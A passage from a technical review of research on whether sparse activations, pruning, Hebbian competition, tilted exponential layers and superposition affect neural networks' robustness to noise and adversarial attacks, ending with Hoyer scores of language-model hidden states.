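Performance fell slightly below the baseline on fog (from 64.5% to 63.3%), elastic distortion (74.8% to 73.8%) and brightness (87.4% to 83.3%), although the caption describes a consistent improvement "against all sorts of corruptions". Performance on most of the other corruptions improved substantially, above all on reduced contrast, where it rose from 23.0% to 76.3%.

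The Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network's lead over adversarial training depends on two corruptions, fog and contrast, on which adversarial training scores only 29.7% and 18.0%. Without them, adversarial training averages 68.8% and the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network 67.5%.

The large gain on contrast may also have little to do with sparsity. Lowering an image's contrast shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels. A filter whose weights sum to zero responds only to such differences, so its activations shrink by the same factor at every location. Divisive normalization then scales them back up. A network with this normalization but no threshold might do equally well.

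### Removing one part at a time

Cekic and colleagues ran an ablation study, training three reduced versions of their network to find out what each removed part contributes.

| Network | Clean | Noise | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 87.3% | 64.0% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
| Without the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian cost | 89.7% | 50.4% | 8.8% | 11.7% |
| Batch instead of divisive normalization | 90.4% | 46.7% | 12.3% | 17.4% |
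| Without the threshold | 89.9% | 37.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Baseline | 92.5% | 26.6% | 10.4% | 13.9% |

Under noise, every reduced version still beats the baseline, and the threshold contributes most. Under attack, the network trained without the cost term does no better than the baseline, even though it keeps the threshold, which sets at least 80% of every channel's activations to zero in each changed block. This is the paper's clearest evidence that sparse activations alone don't make a network robust to adversarial attacks.

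Its L∞ accuracy of 8.8% is below the baseline's 10.4%, but the difference could be chance. Puranik and colleagues later trained the full design five times, and their standard error implies that L∞ accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.85 points. If the reduced version varies as much, a gap of 1.6 points between single runs of the two networks is unremarkable. The network with the cost and divisive normalization but no threshold falls 6.7 points below the baseline, which is too much to explain this way. It is easier to attack than an ordinary network, although it is more accurate under noise.

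The parts therefore depend on each other, at least under attack. The cost term may train filters to match common patterns, which gives strong responses that pass the threshold, while the threshold removes weak responses that an attacker could exploit. The results also fit a less favourable explanation, gradient masking, because the threshold makes the biggest difference under attack and is also the part most likely to cause masking.

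Cekic and colleagues don't give Hoyer scores for the reduced versions, so they report robustness for five networks but compare sparsity for only two, which is too few for a correlation. Those two networks also differ in three ways, so we can't tell whether sparsity or some other effect of the redesign caused the difference in robustness.

In the workshop paper, Cekic and colleagues trained seven networks with zero to six of the new blocks, the most they could train successfully. Each additional block raised accuracy under noise and attack and slightly lowered clean accuracy. These networks would be a better test of the link between sparsity and robustness if they also had sparsity scores, ideally at one layer that is the same in all of them.

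### Matched filters and the tilted exponential layer

Puranik and colleagues kept the aim of sparse, strong activations but derived the competition between filters from a problem in radio reception. A receiver knows M possible signals w₁ to w_M, and what arrives is one of them plus random noise:

x = wᵢ + noise.

If the noise is Gaussian, the receiver needs only the dot product of x with each possible signal wᵢ. Engineers call this matched filtering, because each dot product measures how well x matches one signal. Write aᵢ for the dot product x · wᵢ, ν² for the variance of the noise in each entry, and t for 1/ν², which Puranik and colleagues call the tilt. If all the signals have the same length, the likelihood of x under signal i is proportional to exp(t × aᵢ). When the noise is low, t is large, and small differences between the dot products change the likelihood a lot.

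In a network, the filters play the role of templates and the activations are the dot products. Unlike a receiver, the network doesn't know the templates in advance. It learns them by maximising the average likelihood of its input patches, which leads to the tilted exponential (TEXP) objective:

log( (1/M) × the sum over i of exp(t × aᵢ) ).

As in the earlier network, each filter is normalized to length 1. Increasing the objective therefore rotates filters towards the patch, each in proportion to its share of the sum of exponentials, so the best-matching filter turns the most. This is a smooth version of the Hebbian part of the earlier cost, with no fixed K and no need to sort activations. It is also faster. On the same processor, a pass through the training data took 8.2 seconds with a TEXP layer, 34.6 with the six Hebbian/anti-Hebbian blocks, and 5.9 with neither.

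They tested the objective on artificial data with 20 filters and ten-dimensional inputs. Each input was one of two signals plus noise. After training, some filters lined up with each signal. The rest gave small or negative responses to both, so a later step could suppress them. A "balanced" variant, which subtracts the mean activation first, also rotates the poorly matching filters away.

When the network classifies an image, the layer replaces ReLU and batch normalization with the probability that each template produced the patch:

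pᵢ = exp(t × aᵢ) / (the sum over j of exp(t × aⱼ)).

This function is called a softmax. Each channel then has a threshold, equal to its mean plus half a standard deviation over the locations of the current image, and outputs below it are set to zero. Puranik and colleagues replaced only VGG-16's first layer and gave the objective a weight of 0.001 in training.

### Does the softmax reduce sensitivity?

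The case for robustness rests on how a softmax responds to small changes. With two filters, the first output depends only on the difference between the two activations, d = a₁ − a₂:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−t × d)).

The slope of this S-shaped curve with respect to t × d is p₁ × (1 − p₁). It is 0.25 when the activations are equal and approaches zero as they move apart. Training pushes the activations apart, so a perturbation should have little effect on the output, whereas an active ReLU unit passes on the whole change.

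The argument is sound for large values of t × d, but the values in the VGG-16 experiments are small. Puranik and colleagues used a tilt of 1.92 in the training objective but only 0.192 in the softmax, because test images may be noisier than training images. A first-layer patch has 27 numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the patch's length is at most √27, or about 5.2, and no activation can exceed that in magnitude. The product t × d is then at most 2, and the slope there is 0.105, still 42% of its maximum. For activations of 3 and 1, the slope is 0.241, or 96% of its maximum.

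The same calculation shows that the softmax doesn't make this layer sparse. For the activations [3, 1, 0, 0], the two tilts give very different outputs:

| Tilt | Softmax output | H |
|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | [0.97, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00] | 0.97 |
| 0.192 | [0.36, 0.24, 0.20, 0.20] | 0.06 |

A ReLU would leave these activations unchanged, so their score would stay at 0.74. At the lower tilt, the softmax makes them nearly equal. The zeros in the layer's output must therefore come from the threshold, and much of the robustness must come from something other than a saturated softmax.

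### Results of the tilted exponential layer

Puranik and colleagues trained each network five times and reported averages. The standard errors were mostly about one percentage point or less, and the largest was 1.26. All attacks used AutoAttack, and adversarial training used an L∞ budget of 2/255.

| Network | Clean | Noise | L1 attack, budget 3 | L2 attack, 0.25 | L∞ attack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
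| VGG-16 | 92.3% | 24.8% | 10.1% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| Hebbian/anti-Hebbian | 87.7% | 62.8% | 30.0% | 26.3% | 20.0% |
| TEXP | 88.3% | 75.1% | 46.5% | 50.9% | 41.5% |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 88.0% | 78.8% | 51.3% | 72.6% | 72.8% |
| TEXP, adversarial training | 86.4% | 81.1% | 64.5% | 71.0% | 66.8% |

One TEXP layer does better than six Hebbian/anti-Hebbian blocks on every test, so the number of sparse layers alone doesn't determine robustness. The first layer of the TEXP network might be sparser than any of the six blocks, but the two papers measure sparsity differently, so their sparsity values can't be compared directly.

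The fairest comparison for the TEXP network is ordinary VGG-16 with adversarial training, because their clean accuracies are almost equal (88.3% and 88.0%). The adversarially trained network is more accurate under noise and all three attacks, by more than 31 points under L∞. The TEXP network is more accurate on its worst corruption in CIFAR-10-C, averaged over severities (73.7% compared with 50.5%).

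Adding the TEXP layer to adversarial training lowers accuracy against L∞ attacks, the kind used in training, from 72.8% to 66.8%, but raises accuracy against L1 attacks from 51.3% to 64.5%. An L1 attack can put its whole budget into a few pixels, and the compression by the softmax may limit the effect of a few large changes.

Noise robustness also doesn't require a layer designed for sparsity. AugMix, a data augmentation method that mixes randomly altered copies of each training image, raised an ordinary VGG-16's accuracy under noise to 62.9%, level with the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network. Clean accuracy rose slightly to 93.0%. AugMix gave little protection against L∞ attacks, under which accuracy was 13.6%.

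Puranik and colleagues also list accuracy for each of the 19 corruptions at the highest severity, from a single run. Fifteen improved over VGG-16 and four got worse:

| Corruption | VGG-16 | TEXP |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 63.8% | 51.8% |
| Brightness | 87.9% | 83.2% |
| Saturation | 82.4% | 78.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 75.6% | 75.2% |

The TEXP layer also lowered accuracy on fog with other training methods. With AugMix, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 62.2%, and the effect was similar with two other augmentation methods. The layer helped on fog only with adversarial training, which had already reduced accuracy to 33.2%; adding the layer raised it to 39.0%. With AugMix, the layer left average accuracy over all corruptions and severities unchanged at about 83.5%, although accuracy on the worst corruption rose from 65.1% to 77.3%.

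Puranik and colleagues also found gains under noise on two larger tasks, in experiments they call preliminary. On CIFAR-100, a wide residual network's accuracy under noise rose from 9.6% to 31.4%, while its clean accuracy fell from 81.2% to 78.4%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 62.6% under noise and fell from 75.5% to 72.0% on clean images. They didn't report results under attack for either task.

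### Adding one part at a time

The TEXP ablation starts from ordinary VGG-16 and adds the parts in order, with one run for each network.

| First layer of VGG-16 | Clean | Noise | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.3% | 24.1% | 13.2% | 10.2% |
| Threshold instead of ReLU | 91.6% | 39.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Softmax instead of batch normalization | 90.0% | 60.8% | 36.3% | 24.5% |
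| TEXP objective in training | 88.1% | 75.5% | 51.4% | 42.0% |

Under noise, the threshold, which produces the zeros, adds 15 points, the softmax adds another 22, and the objective adds 15. Under L∞ attack, the objective adds the most, 17.5 points. Puranik and colleagues conclude that pruning activations has only a limited effect by itself, and that the filters must first learn to match the incoming patterns so that strong responses remain after pruning.

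They don't report sparsity for the intermediate versions, but the threshold rule lets us roughly estimate the share of active units. For bell-shaped values, a cutoff half a standard deviation above the mean keeps about 31% of them, whatever the mean and spread. If the distributions have roughly similar shapes, this share is similar in all three modified networks, so it would explain very little of the near doubling in noise accuracy from the first to the last. The Hoyer score could still have changed, since it also depends on how much the surviving activations differ.

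An alternative version of the layer supports the same conclusion. It applies one softmax to all 65,536 activations and keeps 20% of each channel, a stricter limit than 31%. In a single run, it reached 68.4% under noise and 27.6% under L∞ attack, compared with 75.5% and 42.0% for the main version. This is weak evidence because the two versions also differ in their tilts and in the objective's weight.

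Puranik and colleagues trained 17 more networks with the same architecture and data but different tilts and objective weights, and plotted clean accuracy against accuracy on corrupted images. All 17 had a better trade-off than the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network. Adding each network's first-layer Hoyer score to these results would show whether sparsity correlates with robustness within one design.

The attack results should be read with the same caution as those for the earlier network. At the low tilt, the softmax outputs of a typical channel differ little between locations, but any output just below the threshold drops to zero. Each channel behaves almost like a switch, so the gradient at one image gives little information about which channels a small change to the image would turn on or off. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack reduces the risk of overestimating robustness, but an attack that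 ignores the threshold when computing gradients would be a stronger test. Puranik and colleagues describe their attacks as mild and leave strong ones to later work.

### Replications and related networks

The five-run results above include what seems to be the only published rerun of the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network. Puranik and colleagues used the original code and settings, and all four accuracies were within 1.5 points of the 2022 figures. The result is therefore repeatable, but the rerun came from the same research group as the original work. No independent replication of either network seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

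*SoftHebb* (2021) offers some support from an earlier and much simpler network. Its hidden units compete through a softmax and learn by a Hebbian rule, without labels. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), the network withstood Gaussian noise and PGD attacks considerably better than one trained by ordinary gradient descent. The experiments also include a network trained by gradient descent with a softmax in its hidden layer, which helps separate the effect of the learning rule from that of the softmax. This distinction also matters for TEXP. But these are small networks on easy images, and the experiments compare learning rules, not levels of sparsity.

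The more recent *Hebbian Sparse Autoencoder* connects Hebbian competition to sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features. Its training rule combines Hebbian competition with anti-Hebbian updates to learn features from a small language model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent pieces of text). These features reconstructed the embeddings less accurately than those of a sparse autoencoder trained by gradient descent. The abstract covers reconstruction and how selectively units respond to patterns, but not resistance to noise or attack.

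## Other experiments on image classifiers

The Hebbian/anti-Hebbian and TEXP networks each changed several things at once, so their results don't show the effect of sparsity alone. Other experiments either make a network sparser and test its robustness, or train a network on noisy or attacked inputs and measure how sparse it becomes.

### Pruning weights

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, studied sparse weights and sparse activations separately. To make the weights sparse, they repeatedly set a share of the smallest remaining ones to zero and retrained the network. They measured accuracy under a single-step L∞ attack and the average L2 length of the perturbation needed to change the network's answer. They found these perturbations mainly with DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest decision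 boundary under that assumption, and repeats.

For linear classifiers of handwritten digits, pruning raised accuracy under the L∞ attack but left L2 robustness the same or slightly lower. This fits the certified radii of Steunou and colleagues, in which sparse weights help mainly against L∞ attacks. In two small non-linear networks trained on MNIST and two deeper ones trained on CIFAR-10, moderate pruning improved both L∞ and L2 robustness, but both declined once too few weights remained.

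Guo and colleagues also tested two very heavily pruned networks from earlier work. LeNet-300-100 has two fully connected hidden layers, of 300 and 100 units, and LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network.

| Network | Weights at zero | Accuracy under L∞ attack | Average L2 perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, dense | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100, pruned | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
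| LeNet-5, dense | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5, pruned | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The pruned LeNet-300-100 was more robust than the dense version under one norm and less robust under the other. In the retrained networks, L2 robustness sometimes dropped before clean accuracy did, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to how far one can safely prune. Guo and colleagues also cite two other studies of pruning and robustness, which reached opposite conclusions from each other.

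Their theory adds little to these measurements. It bounds how fast a network's output can change near an image, and the expected bound falls as more weights are set to zero. But the proof gets this reduction from the chance that pruning makes every unit in the last hidden layer inactive, which would make the output constant. If each of 100 units had an independent 90% chance of being inactive, the chance that all of them were would be about 0.003%.

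### Penalising activations

To encourage sparse activations, Guo and colleagues added the L1 norm of the activations to the training loss. They did this only on MNIST, where they counted the inactive units feeding the last layer. They don't report Hoyer scores, but a vector with k active units has an L1/L2 ratio of at most √k, so the average share of inactive units sets a minimum for the average score. The minimums for LeNet-5 below assume that 500 units feed the last layer, as in the version common in pruning research.

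| Network | Silent units | H, at least | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L∞ attack | Average L2 perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45.3% | 0.29 | 98.20% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 75.9% | 0.57 | 98.27% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95.2% | 0.87 | 97.96% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51.3% | 0.32 | 99.11% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5 | 97.5% | 0.88 | 99.19% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
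| LeNet-5 | 99.6% | 0.98 | 99.10% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

Both networks are most robust at the middle level of sparsity and least robust at the highest. Clean accuracy hardly changes, so it doesn't explain the pattern. At the highest level, fewer than two of LeNet-5's 500 units are active on average, so the last layer has very little to use in separating ten digits.

This is some of the most direct evidence that activation sparsity affects robustness, because the architecture and the data stay the same, but it is limited. Three levels per network are too few to locate the peak, which seems to lie at very different places in the two networks. The experiments also use an easy task, MNIST, and a weak, single-step attack. The networks keep their ordinary ReLUs, so gradient masking is less likely than with a hard threshold, but these tests can't rule it out.

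### Sparse layers under random noise

Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, made both weights and activations sparse, and tested random noise instead of attacks. Their argument concerns how easily a network mistakes one pattern of activity for another. Suppose a stored pattern has 4 active units out of n, and any pattern that shares at least 2 of them counts as a match. Noise can then silence half of the pattern without preventing the match. The cost is that random patterns sometimes match too. For a random pattern with 4 active units, the probability is

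[ C(4,2) × C(n−4,2) + C(4,3) × C(n−4,1) + 1 ] / C(n,4),

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This gives 24% for 16 units, 1.7% for 64 and 0.1% for 256. If half of the units were active in each pattern, and a match again required half of the active ones, a random pattern would match more than half of the time at any width. Sparse patterns in a wide layer can therefore tolerate a lot of noise with few false matches.

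The calculation assumes that all patterns are equally likely and that activations are similar in size. It also covers only random interference, while an attacker can aim for the rare patterns that match.

Ahmad and Scheinkman built such layers by replacing ReLU with k-winners-take-all, the rule that Xiao and colleagues later used as a defence. They added a boosting step that favours units that have seldom won, so that a few units can't dominate every image. Each unit in the fully connected hidden layer was also connected to only a random subset of its inputs, and the remaining weights stayed at zero throughout training.

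For the noise test on MNIST, they set between 0% and 50% of the pixels to a near-white value, in 11 steps, and averaged the accuracy over all 110,000 resulting images. An ordinary network with two convolutional layers averaged 88.2%, and the fully sparse one 94.3%. With one convolutional layer, the gap was much wider, at 67.8% against 91.2%. The sparse networks were slightly less accurate on clean images.

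They then varied the hidden layer while keeping the convolutional layers sparse, so activations can be compared with weights. "Dense" outputs here come from an ordinary ReLU.

| Hidden layer's outputs | Hidden layer's weights | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy over noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Sparse | 99.1% | 94.3% |
| Sparse | Dense | 98.2% | 91.2% |
| Dense | Sparse | 98.9% | 64.2% |
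| Dense | Dense | 98.9% | 93.0% |

Making the outputs sparse adds 30 points when the weights are sparse, but subtracts about 2 when they are dense. The benefit of sparse activations in this layer therefore depends on the weights that feed it, although the comparison is imperfect because the layers with dense outputs had 1,000 units and those with sparse outputs had 700. The network in the third row did far worse than the ordinary one, so Ahmad and Scheinkman are too generous in concluding that introducing sparsity at any level helps.

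The network in the last row also differs from the ordinary network mainly in its sparse convolutional layers, and it averages 93.0% compared with the ordinary network's 88.2%. This suggests that sparse activations earlier in the network help. But the second of those layers had 64 filters instead of 30, so the extra width may account for part of the gain.

The sparse network gave 29% more correct answers than the ordinary one on recordings of spoken digits mixed with white noise, and their accuracy on clean recordings was nearly the same. A still sparser version gave 23% more. The difference between the two sparse versions is within the variation between runs, so it is only weak evidence that the benefit levels off.

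### Training on noise and finding sparsity

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to the training data, without penalizing activations, and found that fewer units were active as the noise increased.

Their explanation starts with how ReLU affects noise. Suppose noise gives a unit's weighted sum a standard deviation of 1. Because ReLU cuts off everything below zero, the noise raises the unit's average output by 0.40 if the clean sum is exactly zero, 0.08 if it is 1 away from zero on either side, and 0.01 if it is 2 away. Training can reduce this error by keeping the sum far from zero. The noise also makes the output vary. A unit whose sum is far above zero passes on all of the variation, while one whose sum is far below zero passes on almost none. The best arrangement is therefore a unit whose sum is usually well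 below zero and jumps well above it when its output is needed.

A unit can't make its signal stand out from the noise just by growing its weights, because that magnifies the noise equally. It has to respond strongly to a specific pattern and have a negative bias that keeps it inactive otherwise. Units with similar weights also make similar errors, which add up, so training pushes them towards different patterns. When the task was to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from noisy pixels, many units came to resemble the edge detectors in the visual cortex.

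In one experiment, Bricken and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer to classify CIFAR-10 images from 256 numbers computed by a pretrained image network. They trained some of the networks with noise, which they removed towards the end of training, and these networks were still sparser afterwards. On average, 66% of the units were active in the network trained without noise, compared with 55% after training with a noise level of 0.1 and 45% after 0.3. Both noise-trained networks had a validation accuracy of 94.3%, compared with 93.4% without noise.

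An earlier theory held that training on weak noise amounts to penalising how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. Bricken and colleagues report that adding this penalty directly does not make activations sparse, so reducing a network's sensitivity is not enough to produce sparsity, at least in their setting. The sparsity that comes from training on noise depends on the noise being strong enough to push units across the ReLU's threshold.

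The result held for several datasets and widths, and for the hidden layers of a small language model, where the active fraction in one layer fell from 18% to 2%. It did not hold for AlexNet, the only convolutional network tested. Noise on the pixels cut AlexNet's validation accuracy from 82% to about 62%, even after the noise was removed, and the apparent sparsity came from dead units, which respond to no image. A network with dead units is in effect a narrower network with dense activity. This weakens the case for applying the finding to the convolutional classifiers used in most robustness experiments.

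Dead units also make the MNIST results above harder to interpret. According to Bricken and colleagues, an L1 penalty on activations often produces sparsity by killing units. We can't tell from the average share of silent units in the penalised LeNets whether different units respond to different digits or most units never respond.

Bricken and colleagues report the fraction of units that are active, not the Hoyer score. They find that stronger noise gives units' weighted sums longer upper tails, which would tend to raise the Hoyer score too. They make no claim about adversarial robustness, because both noise and sparsity can mask gradients.

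### Superposition

Counting active units makes most sense if each unit represents one feature. Interpretability research often assumes instead that a feature is a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to each other. If features seldom occur together, the network can represent more than n of them by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

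Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Suppose the direction of a target feature has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the network has learned a bias of −0.3 to suppress false readings. On an ordinary image, two of the other features might be active at strength 1. They add 0.2 to the target's reading, and the bias keeps it below zero. An attacker can instead activate all 50 at strength 0.1. This adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is more than enough to overcome the bias, so the network detects a target feature that isn't there. The attacker's change has an L2 length of 0.71 in feature space, compared with 1 for fully activating a single feature.

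Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in toy models. Each model receives 100 numbers, one per feature, compresses them into 20 hidden values, and tries to reconstruct all 100:

output = ReLU(Wᵀ W x + b).

They trained 30 models and varied how often each feature was present in the data, from always to one time in ten. They measured superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units, which is roughly the number of features per unit. They measured vulnerability using perturbations whose L2 length was 10% of the average input's.

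As features became rarer, the models packed in more of them and became easier to attack. With an attack designed for these models, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. The main exception was a dip in vulnerability where features were paired in opposite directions. Each feature then pushes its partner's reading below zero, and the ReLU removes the error.

"Sparsity" in these models means that features rarely occur in the data, and more of it goes with more vulnerability. This doesn't contradict the other experiments, which measure a different quantity. The Hoyer score of the 20 hidden values can't track robustness here, because the hidden layer has no ReLU and rotating its coordinates leaves WᵀW unchanged. The same model, with the same weaknesses, can therefore have a high or a low score. The input's score does rise as features become rarer (it is 0.76 if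 10 of the 100 features are equally active and the rest are zero), but that score describes the data, not the network.

Changing the rarity of features also changes the inputs the attack operates on. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, since fewer active features leave fewer open paths through the output ReLUs. In their reverse experiment, adversarial training on data with the same rarity of features reduced both superposition and vulnerability, and average interference was about twice as high in a standard model as in a robust one.

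### Why robust training leaves less superposition

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy models to look for the mechanism. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training causes the model to drop features that an attacker can easily corrupt, so it represents fewer features and they need to overlap less.

To test this, Elimadi built data with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity. The standard model dropped none at the two highest levels, so it had enough capacity to represent them all.

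The experiment's design makes this striking match almost inevitable. The attack's budget is 10% of the average length of an input. When each feature is present one time in ten, a typical input has about three active strong features. Each has a value between 5.4 and 6, so the budget is about 1. A weak feature is never larger than 0.2. The budget is therefore several times what the attacker needs to overwrite a weak feature, and a model gains nothing by representing one. Elimadi also chose the four levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, and Elimadi leaves testing it in real networks to later research.

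### Sparse autoencoders on robust networks

Nobody knows the true features of a trained image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to measure superposition indirectly. They reasoned that a layer with more superposition has more features, so its activations should be harder to reconstruct from a fixed number of them. They trained autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that were adversarially trained on ImageNet with several L2 budgets. For the same number of active features, autoencoders trained on more robust networks had lower reconstruction error.

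They also counted the features that were active on clean images and on images attacked with PGD or with FGSM, a single-step attack.

| Layer of ResNet-18 | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, images altered by the stronger attack activate 2.8 times as many features as clean images do. This would be expected if attacks work by weakly activating many interfering features. It could also happen because attacked images produce unusual activations, which an autoencoder needs more features to fit. Counting the features activated by images with random noise of the same size would help to separate these explanations. In either case, the comparison is between images, so it doesn't establish that networks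 with sparser activity are harder to attack. The counts are also of autoencoder features, not of the network's own units.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled comparison, though in a language model, GPT-2 Small. Two copies started from the same weights and trained further on the same text, but one, the robust model, also trained on attacks against its token embeddings. In the final comparison, a ten-step attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36.

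Matched sparse autoencoders, each using an average of 32 of 12,288 features per token, then reconstructed the activations at one layer. The mean squared error was 1.160 for the standard model and 1.129 for the robust one, which is 2.65% lower. The difference is small but consistent across three autoencoder seeds. Smaller activations would also give smaller errors, but the gap persisted after normalization, at about 12% in the one seed reported. However, the main comparison includes only one standard model, and Elimadi cites other work in which adversarial training expanded a model's set of features.

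Neither result means that the robust networks had higher Hoyer scores. The two autoencoders for GPT-2 were designed to use the same number of features on average, so even their own activity was equally sparse by that count. More fundamentally, the Hoyer score depends on the network's own units, while an autoencoder can use any directions as its features.

If every activation vector in a layer is a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1), a single feature can reconstruct all of them exactly, although each has a Hoyer score of 0. If instead only two of the four units are ever active, in varying proportions, as in [3, 1, 0, 0] and [1, 2, 0, 0], the Hoyer scores are higher (0.74 and 0.66 for these two vectors). But this layer is harder to reconstruct, because an autoencoder limited to one active feature at a time can only approximate its activations. Rotating all the activations also changes the Hoyer score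 but not the lowest reconstruction error an autoencoder could reach, because its features can rotate with them.

### Hoyer scores of input gradients

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, from October 2026, uses the Hoyer score, but for input gradients instead of activations. Besides the ResNet-18 results described earlier, it covers networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units, trained to distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10 images. Their gradients scored about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, and about 0.20 after L∞ adversarial training. A closely related method, which penalises how much the output can change within the perturbation budget, gave 0.22.

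The score rises because of the norm used in the attack. As in the certified radii of Steunou and colleagues, an L∞ attacker's effect on the output depends on the gradient's L1 norm, and an L2 attacker's on its L2 norm. Training against L∞ attacks therefore favours sparse gradients, while training against L2 attacks does not. The accompanying proof covers networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of unlimited data and hidden units and a shrinking attack budget.

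In ResNet-18, L2 adversarial training improved robustness without raising the Hoyer score, so greater robustness doesn't require sparser gradients.

The scores for the frog and ship networks are also low in absolute terms. With 3,072 input values, a Hoyer score of 0.12 corresponds to an effective number of about 2,390, and 0.20 to about 1,980. Normally distributed random numbers would score 0.21. L∞ training made these gradients sparser, but their effective number is still about two thirds of the number of input values.

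Gradient sparsity depends on which pixels affect the output, and activation sparsity depends on which hidden units respond, so one can be high when the other is low. For example, when four pixels all equal 1 and one hidden unit adds them up while three others output 0, the activations are [4, 0, 0, 0] and score 1, but the gradient is [1, 1, 1, 1] and scores 0. If four units instead all read the same pixel and the output adds them up, the activations are [1, 1, 1, 1] and score 0, but the gradient is [4, 0, 0, 0] and scores 1.

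### The experiments side by side

The rows for Gorton and Lewis are separate because their experiments measure different things.

| Study | What was sparse | Measure | What the researchers varied | Direction found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, weights | Weights | Share of zeros | Amount of pruning | Robustness rises, then falls |
| Guo and colleagues, activations | Units feeding the last layer | Share of silent units | L1 penalty on activations | Robustness rises, then falls |
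| Ahmad and Scheinkman | Activations and weights | Shares of active units and nonzero weights | k-winners layers and fixed sparse connections | Fully sparse networks resist noise better, but results for mixed layers vary |
| Bricken and colleagues | Activations | Active fraction | Noise in training | More noise, fewer active units |
| Gorton and Lewis, toy models | Features in the data | How often a feature is absent | Rarity of features | Rarer features, more vulnerability |
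| Gorton and Lewis, robust ResNet-18 | Autoencoder's code | Reconstruction error at a fixed number of features | Budget of L2 adversarial training | More robust, lower error |
| Gorton and Lewis, attacked images | Autoencoder's code | Number of active features | Clean or attacked images | More active features under attack |
| Elimadi, toy models | Features in the data | Number of features the model drops | Standard or adversarial training | Robust models drop more features |
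| Elimadi, GPT-2 Small | Autoencoder's code | Reconstruction error at an equal number of features | Standard or adversarial training | 2.65% lower error in the robust model |
| *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* | Input gradients | Hoyer score | L∞ training, L2 training and weight decay | Only L∞ training raises the score |

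## Sparsity and stability in language models

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a long vector, called a hidden state, which every layer updates. Researchers have used the Hoyer scores of these vectors to study how stable a model's answers are. These scores are harder to interpret than those of a ReLU layer, because a few extreme values can dominate a hidden state and its axes are partly arbitrary.

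### Scoring a hidden state

The transformer is the standard design for language models. Each of its layers has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 entries, which can be positive or negative, and no activation function sets any of them to zero.

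For a vector with 4,096 entries, √n is 64, so H = (64 − L1/L2) / 63. Scoring each token at each layer gives 3,200 scores for a 100-token prompt in a 32-layer model. *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2026) defines its measure as the average score over the prompt's tokens and over the early, middle or late third of the layers. Elsewhere, the paper describes pooling the token vectors into one vector before scoring it, which can give a very different result. The vectors [4, 1, 0, 0] and [−4, 1, 0, 0] each score 0.79, but their average, [0, 1, 0, 0], scores 1. Averaging first can make signed values look sparser, but not ReLU outputs.

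### Extreme values

Suppose the 4,096 entries come from a standard normal distribution. Their L1 norm is about 3,268 and their L2 norm about 64, so H is about 0.21. Adding a single value of 100 raises the L1 norm only to 3,368 but the L2 norm to 119. H rises to 0.57, and the effective number of active units drops from about 2,600 to 800, although the other entries are unchanged.

Real models contain such values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a massive activation as one that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations were massive. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a magnitude of about 400 in the much smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B. The value of 100 in the example is only about 150 times the median. A value 1,000 times the median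 would raise H to 0.92.

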